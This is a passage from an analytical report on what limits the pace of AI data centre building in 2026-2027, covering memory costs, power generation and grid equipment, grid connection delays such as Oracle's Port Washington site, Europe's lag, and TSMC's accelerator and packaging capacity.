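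The effect on costs is much easier to see. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and NAND flash would make up 47 per cent of the major cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027.

The figure for 2027 looks too high because it implies that spending on everything except memory, including buildings, power equipment and processors, would fall during a building boom. TrendForce expected total capital spending to rise by 98 per cent in 2026 and another 50 per cent in 2027. If 2025 spending is set at 100, the total would be 198 in 2026, with 93 going on memory, and 297 in 2027, with 202 going on memory. Spending on everything else would therefore fall from 105 to 95.

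It also fits badly with TrendForce's later forecasts. In November the firm lowered its estimate of 2027 revenue to $1.15 trillion for DRAM and $419 billion for NAND flash, together 56 per cent more than in 2026. If the cloud companies' memory bill grew at that rate, memory would still be about 49 per cent of their capital spending in 2027. The research firm Gartner (2026) expected the memory industry to grow by only 28 per cent. At that rate the share would fall to 40 per cent. Morgan Stanley's estimate for 2027 is more than half, according to a headline in the Chinese business outlet 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). Around half is probably the safest estimate, unless the cloud companies buy a much larger part of the world's memory than they do now.

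With a share that large, memory prices can slow building even if every server arrives on time, because a fixed budget buys fewer servers. At the 47 per cent share for 2026, $100 of equipment includes $47 of memory. If memory cost a quarter as much, that part would fall to about $12 and the total to about $65, so the same budget would buy about one and a half times as much equipment. This estimate is generous, because the price of HBM has risen much less than that of ordinary DRAM. Even if memory were free, the budget would buy only 1.9 times as much, just short of Hotard's doubling.

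The calculation assumes that cloud companies keep their budgets fixed, but so far they have raised them. DRAMeXchange notes that some already spend more cash than they bring in, and calls the effect of memory prices on their investment plans a key thing to watch. TrendForce suggests that they might put less memory in each system so they can keep buying as many AI chips as planned. That would maintain the number of servers, but each could handle fewer users or shorter documents at once.

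### Phones and PCs

Much of the extra memory for servers would otherwise have gone into phones and PCs. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20 per cent, according to TechRadar, and the research firm IDC expects smartphone shipments to drop 16.7 per cent in 2026 as a whole. Apple reportedly cut its orders for iPhone 18 Pro components after raising the phones' starting prices by $100. Other makers keep prices the same but include less memory. DRAMeXchange expects phone and notebook shipments to fall again in 2027.

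Samsung both sells memory and needs it for its own phones. It made a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, roughly $80 billion, in the third quarter, while its mobile and network division made a loss. Team Group's sales to other businesses rose from 24.6 per cent of its revenue in the first three quarters of 2025 to 64.6 per cent a year later, which Chen attributed to the market rather than to any company plan. Smaller manufacturers such as Nanya and Winbond are filling part of the gap the big three have left in older kinds of DRAM. Nanya's revenue grew by almost 60 per cent in one quarter, according to Evertiq, but at $4.2 billion it is still a small fraction of Samsung's.

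OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained on a podcast that PCs hold too much of the scarce supply of DRAM and called this "quite terrible", TechRadar reports. After a backlash, he said the remark had been taken out of context. An AI company does have reason to want that memory, but TrendForce estimates that HBM and RDIMMs, the standard memory modules for servers, will account for 51 per cent of all DRAM bits in 2026, which would leave less than half for PCs and all other uses.

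This makes it very hard to double the number of servers quickly. With the same memory in each server, twice as many would need 102 per cent of the world's 2026 output, leaving nothing for phones, PCs and cars. The shortfall would be even larger in practice, because a factory that switches from phone memory to HBM makes fewer bits. TrendForce expects the combined supply of server DRAM and HBM to grow by 27 per cent in 2027. Unless each server uses much less memory, doubling their number will have to wait for the new factories.

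TrendForce also puts the 2026 shortfall of DRAM at only 1 to 2 per cent, but that figure leaves out the demand that high prices have already driven away. Phones that nobody made because memory was too expensive, for example, do not count as unmet demand. If memory returned to its old price, buyers would want far more than an extra 1 or 2 per cent. Even this small gap helps explain why prices rose so steeply, because a cloud company with an expensive building and accelerators to fill will pay very high prices for the last few per cent of the memory it needs.

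### The risk of a later glut

The factories meant to end the shortage could produce too much memory. Shih has warned that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived. Howell (2026) also raises the risk of overcapacity, in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS.

Buyers have become a little more careful. Companies in the supply chain have been reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028 since early in the fourth quarter, according to the TrendForce outlook in 第一财经. They worry that changes in American policy could affect the pace of data centre building and that Nvidia may change how it finances smaller cloud companies. Spot prices fell by just under 1 per cent in late November, too little to mean much. In TrendForce's weaker scenario, server makers cut their purchases and buyers across the supply chain start using up their stocks. Orders would then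 fall further than use, as they have in earlier downturns.

Samsung sees less danger. Kim Yong-kwan, a senior executive in its chip division, said in November that specialist AI cloud companies make up only about 8 per cent of the market, so money trouble at some of them would be unlikely to threaten AI's overall growth. Samsung has an interest in persuading investors of this. The argument also covers only the smaller cloud companies, and a cut by one or two of the hyperscalers would matter far more.

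Long-term contracts could soften a fall in memory prices. TechInsights expects them to make the market less volatile, because large buyers will depend less on spot prices. That will work only if buyers honour the contracts when memory is cheaper elsewhere, or if the penalties for breaking them are large enough to make buyers comply. Neither condition has been tested in a boom on this scale.

A glut would hurt memory makers but help anyone still building data centres. In GF Securities' main scenario, DRAM falls from a peak of $16 per gigabyte in 2027 to $8 in 2028. In its most extreme case, the price falls 75 per cent, to about $4. Even at $8 per gigabyte, or $1 per gigabit, builders would be paying roughly what server memory cost at the peak of the 2018 boom.

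## Why is electricity short, and how does that slow data centres?

When Hotard named energy as a shortage, he could have meant power stations, grid connections, or equipment such as turbines and transformers, any of which can delay a data centre. In the United States, connections and equipment seem to cause more of the delay than a lack of electricity itself. Companies can avoid many of these delays by paying more or by using less power when demand is high, but paying more doesn't shorten a regulator's review of a new power line.

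### Generation

Data centres use only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), but they cluster in a few places. In the United States they used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average of about 20 gigawatts, or 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency finding that data centres' worldwide electricity demand grew by 17 per cent in 2025. AI data centres alone had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of that year, comparable to New York State's peak use, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

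American utilities were not used to this sort of growth. Electricity demand had risen by less than 1 per cent a year for two decades, according to Anthropic. The company expects AI in the United States to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Drawing 50 gigawatts all year would use about 11 per cent as much electricity as the country used in 2023. Anthropic needs some of this power itself, so it has a reason to make the problem sound urgent.

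Electricity is short mostly when demand peaks. Power stations have to generate electricity at the moment someone uses it, so a grid needs enough of them for the hottest afternoon or coldest morning of the year. Many stand idle for much of the remaining time. A data centre runs day and night, so it adds to demand during the peaks too. A utility can therefore have plenty of electricity in April and still be unable to promise a new customer any for August.

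Meeting a higher peak requires new power stations, and for data centres these are often gas plants. A gas plant can run at any hour and fits on a small site, but its developer needs a turbine, a gas supply, an air permit and usually a grid connection. Solar farms are quicker to build but produce nothing at night, so they need batteries or another power source. New nuclear plants take much longer to build. Meta's agreements with Vistra, TerraPower and Oklo cover up to 6.6 gigawatts of existing and new nuclear capacity, but only by 2035, according to TrendForce.

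### Turbines, transformers and switchgear

Developers face a very long wait for large gas turbines. GE Vernova, a power equipment company, had 116 gigawatts of turbines on order or reserved at the end of June 2026, up from 100 gigawatts three months earlier. Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 gigawatts, and Mitsubishi had one of 35 gigawatts for its large turbines (Jaffe, 2026).

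In the second quarter GE Vernova shipped 3 gigawatts of turbines and signed agreements for 20. At that rate, delivering 116 gigawatts would take almost ten years. The company can offer delivery in 2031 because it is raising output to 24 gigawatts a year by 2028, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. That would be twice its second-quarter rate. But new orders keep coming in, and the company expects to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2026, according to ServerNews' Russian report *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026).

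Turbine makers have much the same reason as memory makers to expand slowly. Orders collapsed after the American gas boom of around 2000, leaving them with factories they didn't need. Higher prices now make expansion more attractive. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50 per cent higher than in 2025. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has also overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of American turbine orders, according to a ServerNews headline.

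The backlog is a poor measure of data centre demand, though. Data centre operators are only about 20 per cent of GE Vernova's roughly 100 turbine customers, although utilities also buy turbines to supply data centres. Part of the backlog is also reservations, which hold a place on the production line for customers who may still drop out. Customers converted 10 gigawatts of reservations into firm orders in the second quarter, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026).

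Even a data centre that buys no turbines needs transformers and switchgear. Power travels long distances at hundreds of thousands of volts, and transformers lower the voltage to a level the building's equipment can use. Switchgear is the set of switches and circuit breakers that cuts off a faulty section before it damages the rest. A large site needs transformers and switchgear in its substation and inside its buildings, and the power stations and lines that supply it need them too.

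Transformers now take four or five years to arrive, up from 24 to 30 months, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. Those figures probably describe the largest units. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI sites open in under two years, so their owners cannot all have waited that long after choosing a site. They presumably ordered early, bought from someone else's stock or used smaller units. A hyperscaler can order transformers for many sites at once and decide later where each one goes, which would be much harder for a developer building a single campus.

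GE Vernova's accounts give a rough idea of whether the wait for electrical equipment is getting longer. Data centres bought more electrical equipment from the company in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025 (Storrow, 2026, *Data centers order more power equipment than ever before*). By the third quarter, its electrification division had an equipment backlog of $42.2 billion, up 60 per cent in a year (Phillips, 2026, *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group*). The division's quarterly revenue rose 51 per cent to $3.9 billion. The backlog therefore equals about 2.7 years of revenue at the current rate, up from about 2.6 a year earlier.

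So deliveries have nearly kept up with orders in dollar terms. Some of the revenue growth probably reflects higher prices, and some may have come with Prolec GE, a transformer maker that GE Vernova bought out for about $5.3 billion in the first quarter. GE Vernova has also agreed to buy Trench, which makes high-voltage equipment, for a reported $9 billion, but neither purchase adds to the number of factories worldwide.

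### Grid connections

Before a new data centre can connect to the grid, the grid operator simulates how it would affect power flows around the region, including when a line or a power station fails. If something would overload, the operator works out what to upgrade and who will pay. The customer then signs an agreement, and the utility orders equipment and builds. When a project drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies for projects behind it in the queue, because those studies included it.

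According to Works in Progress, the median wait to connect a power plant to the grid was less than 20 months in 2005 and later rose to 55 months. Data centres usually go through a separate process, so these figures don't measure their waits. But a plant's wait can also delay a data centre if the utility cannot promise it power until the plant connects. Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Bottleneck* describes waits of several years for data centres in markets from Northern Virginia to Texas. It draws on a report by Bloom Energy, which sells equipment for generating power on site and so benefits when customers decide not to rely on the grid.

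Queues also contain data centres that nobody will build. If a place in the queue is cheap, a developer can apply to several utilities for the same project and keep whichever offer comes first. Data centre requests to the utility AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 in 2025, after new rules made large customers pay for most of the capacity they reserved, even if they didn't use it. The length of a queue is therefore poor evidence for Hotard's doubling, though 13 gigawatts is still a lot for one utility.

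### Oracle's site in Port Washington

Vantage has put up buildings for Oracle's data centre in Port Washington, Wisconsin, but the site lacks a power line big enough to run it. The data centre is part of Stargate, OpenAI's building programme, and needs 1.3 gigawatts, of which about 902 megawatts would go to servers and network equipment. The largest electricity customer in Wisconsin today uses less than 100 megawatts. These figures appear in 华尔街见闻's *美国反对浪潮加剧* (2026), a Chinese business report that summarises work by the data centre research firm Aterio.

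The American Transmission Company (ATC) has to build a high-voltage line to supply the site, and it needs approval from the state's Public Service Commission. The commission accepted ATC's application as complete in December 2025. ATC then added or refiled 564 documents, including new routes. On 6 August 2026 the commission withdrew its acceptance (Tomich, 2026, *Wisconsin tells $1.4B data center power line to start over*). The chair, Summer Strand, said the number of changes had made it hard for the public and other parties to take part. ATC applied again on 18 September, and the legal timetable restarted.

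ATC had planned to build the line between December 2026 and the end of 2027, to fit Oracle's promise to deliver computing capacity in the second half of 2027. Aterio now considers three possible timetables.

| Aterio's scenario | Some power | Full 1.3 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| Middle | December 2027 | October 2028 |
| Slow | June 2028 | April 2029 |

The later dates follow fairly directly from the rules. The commission had until 19 October to decide whether the new application was complete. It then has 180 days to approve or reject the line, and ATC must give six months' notice before starting work. If construction takes a year, as originally planned, the line will be ready in October 2028. But the commission can extend its review by another 180 days, and Aterio found that it had done so in every comparable case, with reviews of lines of this voltage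 taking 355 to 358 days. A similar extension would delay the line to April 2029, so the slow scenario is probably the best guess, and full power would come around 16 months late.

The estimated cost of the line has also risen, from $1.3–1.7 billion to $2.48–2.72 billion. About $1.1 billion of the new estimate is for a system that keeps the grid stable, which Oracle has agreed to pay for. Without that system, the estimate is $1.4–1.6 billion, so if the original estimate also left it out, the line itself has hardly become more expensive.

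Oracle had a separate dispute with the commission about credit. Wisconsin wants large customers with a credit rating below A- to put up collateral, so that other customers don't pay if a data centre company fails. Oracle, rated BBB-, said it might have to post $7 billion (Stan, 2026, *Oracle faces a $7bn bill to power its Wisconsin AI hub*). It sued, then dropped the case in August (Kiefer, 2026, *Oracle Drops Lawsuit Opposing Wisconsin Data Center Credit Rules*). In July, the local utility, We Energies, had told investors that the project was on schedule despite the dispute (Wisconsin Watch, 2026, *We Energies says Oracle dispute won’t derail Port Washington data center*). The utility may well have been right about the lawsuit, but within days of its statement the commission withdrew its acceptance of the power line application.

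The amount the utility would have to build helps explain the rule. *Oracle's Wisconsin Data Center Unmasked* (Raman, 2026) reports that We Energies has told regulators that data centres could double its energy demand. If the utility built for that demand and Oracle left, someone else would have to pay for the unused plants and lines.

Oracle says guaranteeing the collateral could cost it more than $100 million a year. A late power line could cost it much more. Goldman Sachs estimates that a hyperscaler needs about $11.6 billion of AI revenue a year from each gigawatt to earn a 15 per cent return. For 902 megawatts, that is about $870 million a month. Oracle would lose less than this, because it can put off buying servers and may collect much of the revenue later. It still has good reason to pay for a faster line, but nobody can sell it one. New turbines and cheaper memory would not help either,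 because the line lacks the commission's permission.

### Generating power on site

A developer can avoid part of the wait by generating electricity beside the data centre. Developers in the United States planned about 56 gigawatts of such capacity in 2024 and 2025, including more than 20 in Texas, according to TrendForce. That is several times the data centre capacity that opens in a year, so many of these projects will probably be built in the distant future or never.

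On-site gas plants also need turbines, so developers who build them to avoid waiting for a grid connection often have to wait for turbines instead. Some use smaller machines, including turbines adapted from jet engines. GE Vernova took orders for 61 of these in the second quarter. Fuel cells and large piston engines are other options. These usually cost more per unit of electricity than a large plant, but a developer can install them a few at a time.

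A site that relies on its own power also needs spare generators. Suppose a 1.3 gigawatt data centre uses 26 turbines of 50 megawatts, and each is available 95 per cent of the time. All of them are available at once only 26 per cent of the time (0.95 to the 26th power), so the owner has to buy several more or connect to the grid for backup. The grid also keeps the frequency of the current steady, which is another reason most large campuses stay connected, as TrendForce notes.

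Permits are another limit, because turbines pollute the air near people's homes. SpaceXAI faces a possible $6.1 million fine over a data centre in Mississippi and a new legal dispute about gas turbines, according to another ServerNews headline. The fine would hardly deter a company with a gigawatt of servers, which have to earn that much about every five hours on Goldman Sachs' estimate. A court order to switch off the turbines would be much more serious.

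Batteries can cover short gaps in supply. A battery that can supply one gigawatt for four hours stores four gigawatt-hours. At an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $800 million, about 2 per cent of Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a gigawatt of data centre. It can cover a summer evening when air conditioning raises demand, then recharge overnight. In a cold spell lasting several days, it would run out on the first day unless the grid had spare power at night to recharge it.

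### Using less power at peak times

Since grids have spare capacity for most of the year, a data centre could connect sooner by agreeing to use less power when they don't. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University tried to estimate how much new demand this would allow. They used several years of hourly demand data from 22 areas, which together serve about 95 per cent of American peak demand. They treated the highest demand each area had already met, in summer and in winter, as the most it could supply. They then added constant new demand and calculated how much of it would have to switch off to keep the total under that limit.

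Suppose a grid can supply 100 gigawatts, and new data centres on it use 10. They can run at full power whenever other demand is 90 gigawatts or less. If other demand exceeds 90 gigawatts for 100 hours a year, by an average of 4 gigawatts, the data centres have to give up 400 of the 87,600 gigawatt-hours they would have used that year, or just under 0.5 per cent.

Across the 22 areas, Norris and colleagues found room for 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25 per cent of their electricity over the year, 98 gigawatts at 0.5 per cent and 126 gigawatts at 1 per cent. The cuts would last about two hours on average. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, rounds the middle result to 100 gigawatts and notes that it assumes no new power supply or grid upgrades.

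Those 98 gigawatts would last about eight years even if data centre building worldwide doubled from its 2025 rate, to about 12 gigawatts a year, and every new site were in the United States.

The real figure is likely to be much smaller. The calculation compares total demand with total supply in each area, but leaves out whether the lines to a particular site can carry the power. Port Washington would need its line even if Oracle agreed to switch off on every hot afternoon. Electric cars, heating and new factories will also use some of the spare capacity. The 98 gigawatts are spread over the whole country, while developers want a lot of power in a few places. But even half of the 98 gigawatts would cover about four years of building at the doubled rate.

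Giving up 0.5 per cent of a year's electricity is equivalent to shutting down for 44 hours. On Goldman Sachs' figure for the revenue a gigawatt needs, that would cost about $58 million a year, much less than a month's delay. A data centre could instead run its servers on batteries or backup generators, or move some work to another site. Most sites own diesel generators that could run the servers for a few hours, but air permits often restrict their use to emergencies and tests. Training a model is fairly easy to pause, but answering users is harder because people tend to use AI most during the day, when the grid is often busy too.

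So it is a little odd that flexible connections aren't already standard. This is probably partly because utilities have little experience with customers this large and cannot be sure they will switch off when asked. If the data centres don't switch off, other people may lose power. Utilities could insist on automatic controls and heavy penalties, but regulators would normally have to approve the terms. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls for turning flexible demand into an asset for the grid.

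### Building somewhere else

Developers can also build where power is available sooner. TechRepublic notes that shortages in the United States are mostly local, so another state may have spare power. Training doesn't need to happen near users, and a company can divide it between sites. Epoch AI has described a 10 gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, which would need very fast network links of the kind Nokia sells.

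eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* reports that some companies have considered leaving the United States if the waits don't improve. The Gulf states offer energy and capital but carry political risk. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026, during the war in Iran, that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of computing power but could slow data centre building and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

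Newer chips also do more calculations with the same amount of power. The energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI, so replacing two-year-old chips would roughly double the calculations a site can do on the same power connection. But replacing them is expensive and requires a lot of memory, which is already scarce.

### Does scarce power stop building or make it dearer?

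In *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, written for Epoch AI in December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman, Josh You and Jean-Stanislas Denain concluded that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. In *The real bottleneck*, a newsletter that draws on their work, fullmetalresearcher writes that companies that spend enormous sums on chips will pay extra for reliable electricity.

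By a rough estimate, electricity makes up 12 per cent of the yearly cost of owning and running a large data centre. A data centre with one gigawatt of IT power draws about 1.3 gigawatts in total. At an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour, the electricity to run it at full power costs about $800 million a year. The servers and network equipment cost $26 billion, or $5.2 billion a year if they last five years. Construction costs $12 billion, or $0.6 billion a year over 20 years. The total is $6.6 billion a year, leaving out interest and staff. If the price of electricity doubled, that total would rise by only 12 per cent.

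Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gave an older estimate of $10 billion per gigawatt for the facility and $20 billion for the chips. Chips are two-thirds of that cost, close to the share for servers and network equipment in Epoch AI's figures, so the argument is much the same with either set of numbers.

CSIS, by contrast, treats electricity supply as the bottleneck on American AI, and Anthropic says the country's energy system isn't equipped for such rapid growth. The best reply to Epoch AI is probably that paying more for equipment doesn't increase the total supply until manufacturers have expanded. If one company outbids another for a turbine that leaves the factory in 2028, the other goes without, and the industry as a whole builds no more than before. This objection matters for Hotard's claim because he was talking about the whole industry.

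Epoch AI's view looks more accurate over a period of several years. Turbine prices have jumped, manufacturers are expanding, and developers are finding other sources of power, as one would expect if scarcity mainly made building more expensive. Developers also opened a record amount of capacity in 2025 despite the shortages. Over the next year or two, though, a missing power line or transformer can stop a site completely, and Port Washington is unlikely to be the only site affected.

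Electricity supply also looks easier to double than memory supply, which can't double until the new factories open. American grids may already have room for several years of data centre building at twice the pace, if utilities offer flexible connections and developers can get the transformers.

### Europe

Hotard is more worried about Europe. "The issue today is Europe doesn't have the infrastructure," he told Reuters on 23 April 2026 (Lo Nostro and Olenska). He praised the European Union's plans for AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training models, but wasn't sure investment was moving fast enough. The Reuters report attributed Europe's slow progress to regulation and energy.

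Europe is far behind the United States in AI computing power. All its major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In May 2025 the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters.

Long waits for grid connections are part of the explanation. In 2025 the energy think tank Ember put the average wait at seven to ten years in Europe's main data centre hubs (Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin). Port Washington's probable delay of 16 months is short by comparison. Data centres used more than a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, which helps explain why the grid around Dublin has little room for more. Waits are generally shorter away from these cities, and AI training could move there more easily than services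 that need a quick response.

The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories in February 2025, but according to Dina, Europe's AI programme had only about €1 billion of public money committed in October 2026. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, that would pay for roughly 30 megawatts of data centre capacity, about 3 per cent of New Carlisle's. The EU hopes that private investors will add much more.

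Public money explains little of the gap with the United States, where four hyperscalers plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. Europe has no company that builds on close to that scale. Hotard's two complaints also call for different remedies. More money for servers won't open a data centre in Frankfurt that has to wait until the 2030s for a grid connection, so governments might achieve more by speeding up the construction of power lines and substations. Even with plentiful electricity, Europe would have to persuade the American hyperscalers to build there or find European customers with enough money to replace them.

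## If memory and electricity were plentiful, what would limit building next?

Accelerators would probably be the next limit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of them, expects demand to stay above supply in 2027, and it will need about two years to double the capacity of one critical production step. At first, more memory and electricity would speed up building by much less than a factor of two. A shortage of electricians and local opposition could also slow building, though their effects are harder to express in gigawatts.

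### The scarcest input sets the pace

A data centre needs memory, electricity, accelerators and builders, and having more of one doesn't make up for a lack of another. If each gigawatt needs a fixed amount of every input, the number of gigawatts that can open in a year is:

pace = the smallest of (supply of each input ÷ amount needed per gigawatt)

Economists call this a Leontief production function. Dividing the supply of each input by the amount needed per gigawatt gives the number of gigawatts that input could support. If manufacturers could supply 30 million memory modules a year and each gigawatt needed 3 million, there would be enough memory for 10 gigawatts.

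In an example with invented numbers, there is enough memory to build 10 gigawatts of data centres a year, enough power for 11, enough accelerators for 13 and enough skilled labour for 14.

| What changes | Memory | Power | Accelerators | Skilled labour | Pace (gigawatts a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 10 |
| Memory doubles | 20 | 11 | 13 | 14 | 11 |
| Power doubles | 10 | 22 | 13 | 14 | 10 |
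| Memory and power double | 20 | 22 | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| All four double | 20 | 22 | 26 | 28 | 20 |

Doubling memory and power raises the pace by only 30 per cent, from 10 to 13 gigawatts. Most of the extra memory and power would go unused, because 30 per cent more memory and 18 per cent more power would have been enough. To reach 20 gigawatts, the industry would also need 54 per cent more accelerators and 43 per cent more skilled labour.

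The result depends on how much slack the other inputs have, and they are unlikely to have much. Companies don't knowingly order accelerators for buildings they can't power. TSMC looks at customers' finances, data centre construction and electricity supply before it decides how many chip plants to build, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a Korean report on the company's October earnings call. A power shortage that people expect to last therefore also reduces the number of chip plants. If electricity suddenly became plentiful, the missing plants would take years to build.

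### Making accelerators

Making an accelerator takes two main steps. TSMC first etches the processors into silicon wafers using its most advanced processes, labelled 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre. It then joins the processors to their HBM, a step called packaging. In TSMC's main packaging method, CoWoS, the processors and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with wiring fine enough for the thousand or more data lines each stack needs. An accelerator is useless until both steps are done, so the formula applies inside the chip industry too.

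In June 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters that "we are trying not to become the bottleneck", as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. Six weeks later, in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), he told analysts that packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". Customers may take their packaging elsewhere, which Wei said he would welcome because TSMC earns most of its money from wafers and would sell more of them.

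Wafers are also in short supply. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages in both advanced processes and packaging, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the capacity.

TSMC is expanding both steps. The dates for new plants come from the October call, which 华尔街见闻 transcribed in Chinese. The packaging figures are less certain because they come from the trade press, not TSMC. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) gives the figures for 2026 and 2028, and *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) gives the 2027 figure.

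| Step | Expansion | When |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | About 130,000 wafers a month | End of 2026 |
| Packaging | At least 200,000 wafers a month | 2027 |
| Packaging | 260,000 wafers a month | By 2028 |
| 2-nanometre wafers | Yearly capacity more than doubles | 2027 |
| 3-nanometre wafers | New plant in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| 3-nanometre wafers | Second plant in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
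| 3-nanometre wafers | Another new plant in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| 3-nanometre wafers | Second plant in Japan | 2028 |

Packaging would grow by about 54 per cent to 200,000 wafers a month, and by another 30 per cent to 260,000. This growth is hard to speed up. The machines take six to eight months to arrive and a new packaging plant takes three years to reach full output, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026), a Hungarian report.

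More wafers don't yield proportionally more accelerators, because packages are getting bigger. Chipmakers measure packages in reticles, where one reticle is the largest area a machine can print in a single exposure, about 858 square millimetres. TSMC now mass-produces packages of 5 reticles and is developing sizes of 9 and 14. By area alone, a standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for 16 packages of 5 reticles, 9 packages of 9, or 5 packages of 14. The total processor and memory area per wafer is about 80 reticles for the first two sizes but only 70 for the largest, because the leftover silicon is too small for another package. The real numbers are lower because rectangular packages don't fill a round wafer. Bigger packages also slow the machines down and take longer to test, HardverFokusz.hu reports.

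TSMC is building much faster than usual, with about 20 plants under construction or being fitted out, compared with the normal four or five, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*, a Chinese report on its results. In the past, its total capacity grew by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year. At 7 per cent a year, it would take about ten years to double. Most of the new capacity is for advanced processes, so the part that matters for AI will grow much faster than that.

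TSMC's budget doesn't point to another doubling on top of these plans. The company expects capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. For 2027, analysts on average expect $75 billion, about a fifth more, while UBS forecasts $90 billion, 45 per cent more.

Money may not be holding TSMC back, though. In July its finance chief said he foresaw no bottlenecks in the expansion, but by October the company was calling the supply of chipmaking machines tight. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so to meet its budget it would have to spend at least $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, more than in any earlier quarter of 2026.

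Reports of the October call differ on whether the shortage will get worse. 박 writes that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that Wei said the gap was still large but he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders. By either account, TSMC doesn't expect to have chips to spare in 2027.

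### Are accelerators already the limit?

In January 2026 TSMC's managers said that the supply of its wafers was already the real bottleneck for AI, because the big cloud companies had planned their electricity five or six years earlier, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary and transcript. In August Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that the growth of companies that develop frontier models was "limited by compute", Fortune (2026) reports. TSMC and Nvidia both benefit when investors believe that customers will buy every chip they can get.

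Nvidia's sales suggest that accelerators aren't much scarcer than powered buildings. Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October, 110 per cent more than a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that servers and network equipment cost $26 billion per gigawatt. Even if Nvidia received all of it, one quarter's sales would equip about 4.1 gigawatts. That is between a third and a half of the 8 to 11 gigawatts that Sightline's forecast implies will open in all of 2026, and the 4.1 gigawatts excludes capacity using the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

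The comparison is rough because higher prices mean that the same revenue buys fewer gigawatts, some chips go into sites that Sightline doesn't track, and customers buy accelerators some time before a site opens. But if chips were by far the scarcest input, sales would probably be well below what the new buildings could hold, and they don't seem to be.

The main limit on building probably differs between companies. A small developer with a late grid connection would benefit immediately from more electricity, but would then compete for chips with hyperscalers that secured their power years ago.

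Nvidia has raised its forecast for revenue growth in fiscal 2028, which covers most of 2027, from 70 per cent to about 75 per cent, according to Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*. Its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Its total commitments to suppliers and customers have reached $540 billion, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

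Nvidia's revenue could grow by 75 per cent without a 75 per cent increase in accelerators. If TSMC's packaging grows by 54 per cent and Nvidia keeps the same share of it, Nvidia needs about 14 per cent more revenue from each packaged wafer (1.75 ÷ 1.54). That increase could come partly from better products and partly from higher prices. Shilov notes that rising costs have led Nvidia to change its pricing for that year.

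### Electricians and other builders

A data centre requires many more electricians than an ordinary warehouse of the same size, because much of the work is connecting transformers, switchgear, batteries, generators and racks. In the United States, an electrician's apprenticeship typically takes four or five years. Someone who starts at the end of 2026 will qualify around 2031, too late to help if the pace of building suddenly doubles.

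The trade group Associated Builders and Contractors estimated that American construction needed 439,000 extra workers in 2025 and 349,000 in 2026. The group represents employers, who gain from programmes that train or admit more workers. Its figures also cover every kind of construction, so they don't show how many gigawatts of data centres the present workforce could build. The lower figure for 2026 suggests that a data centre boom can coincide with a smaller overall shortage if other construction slows.

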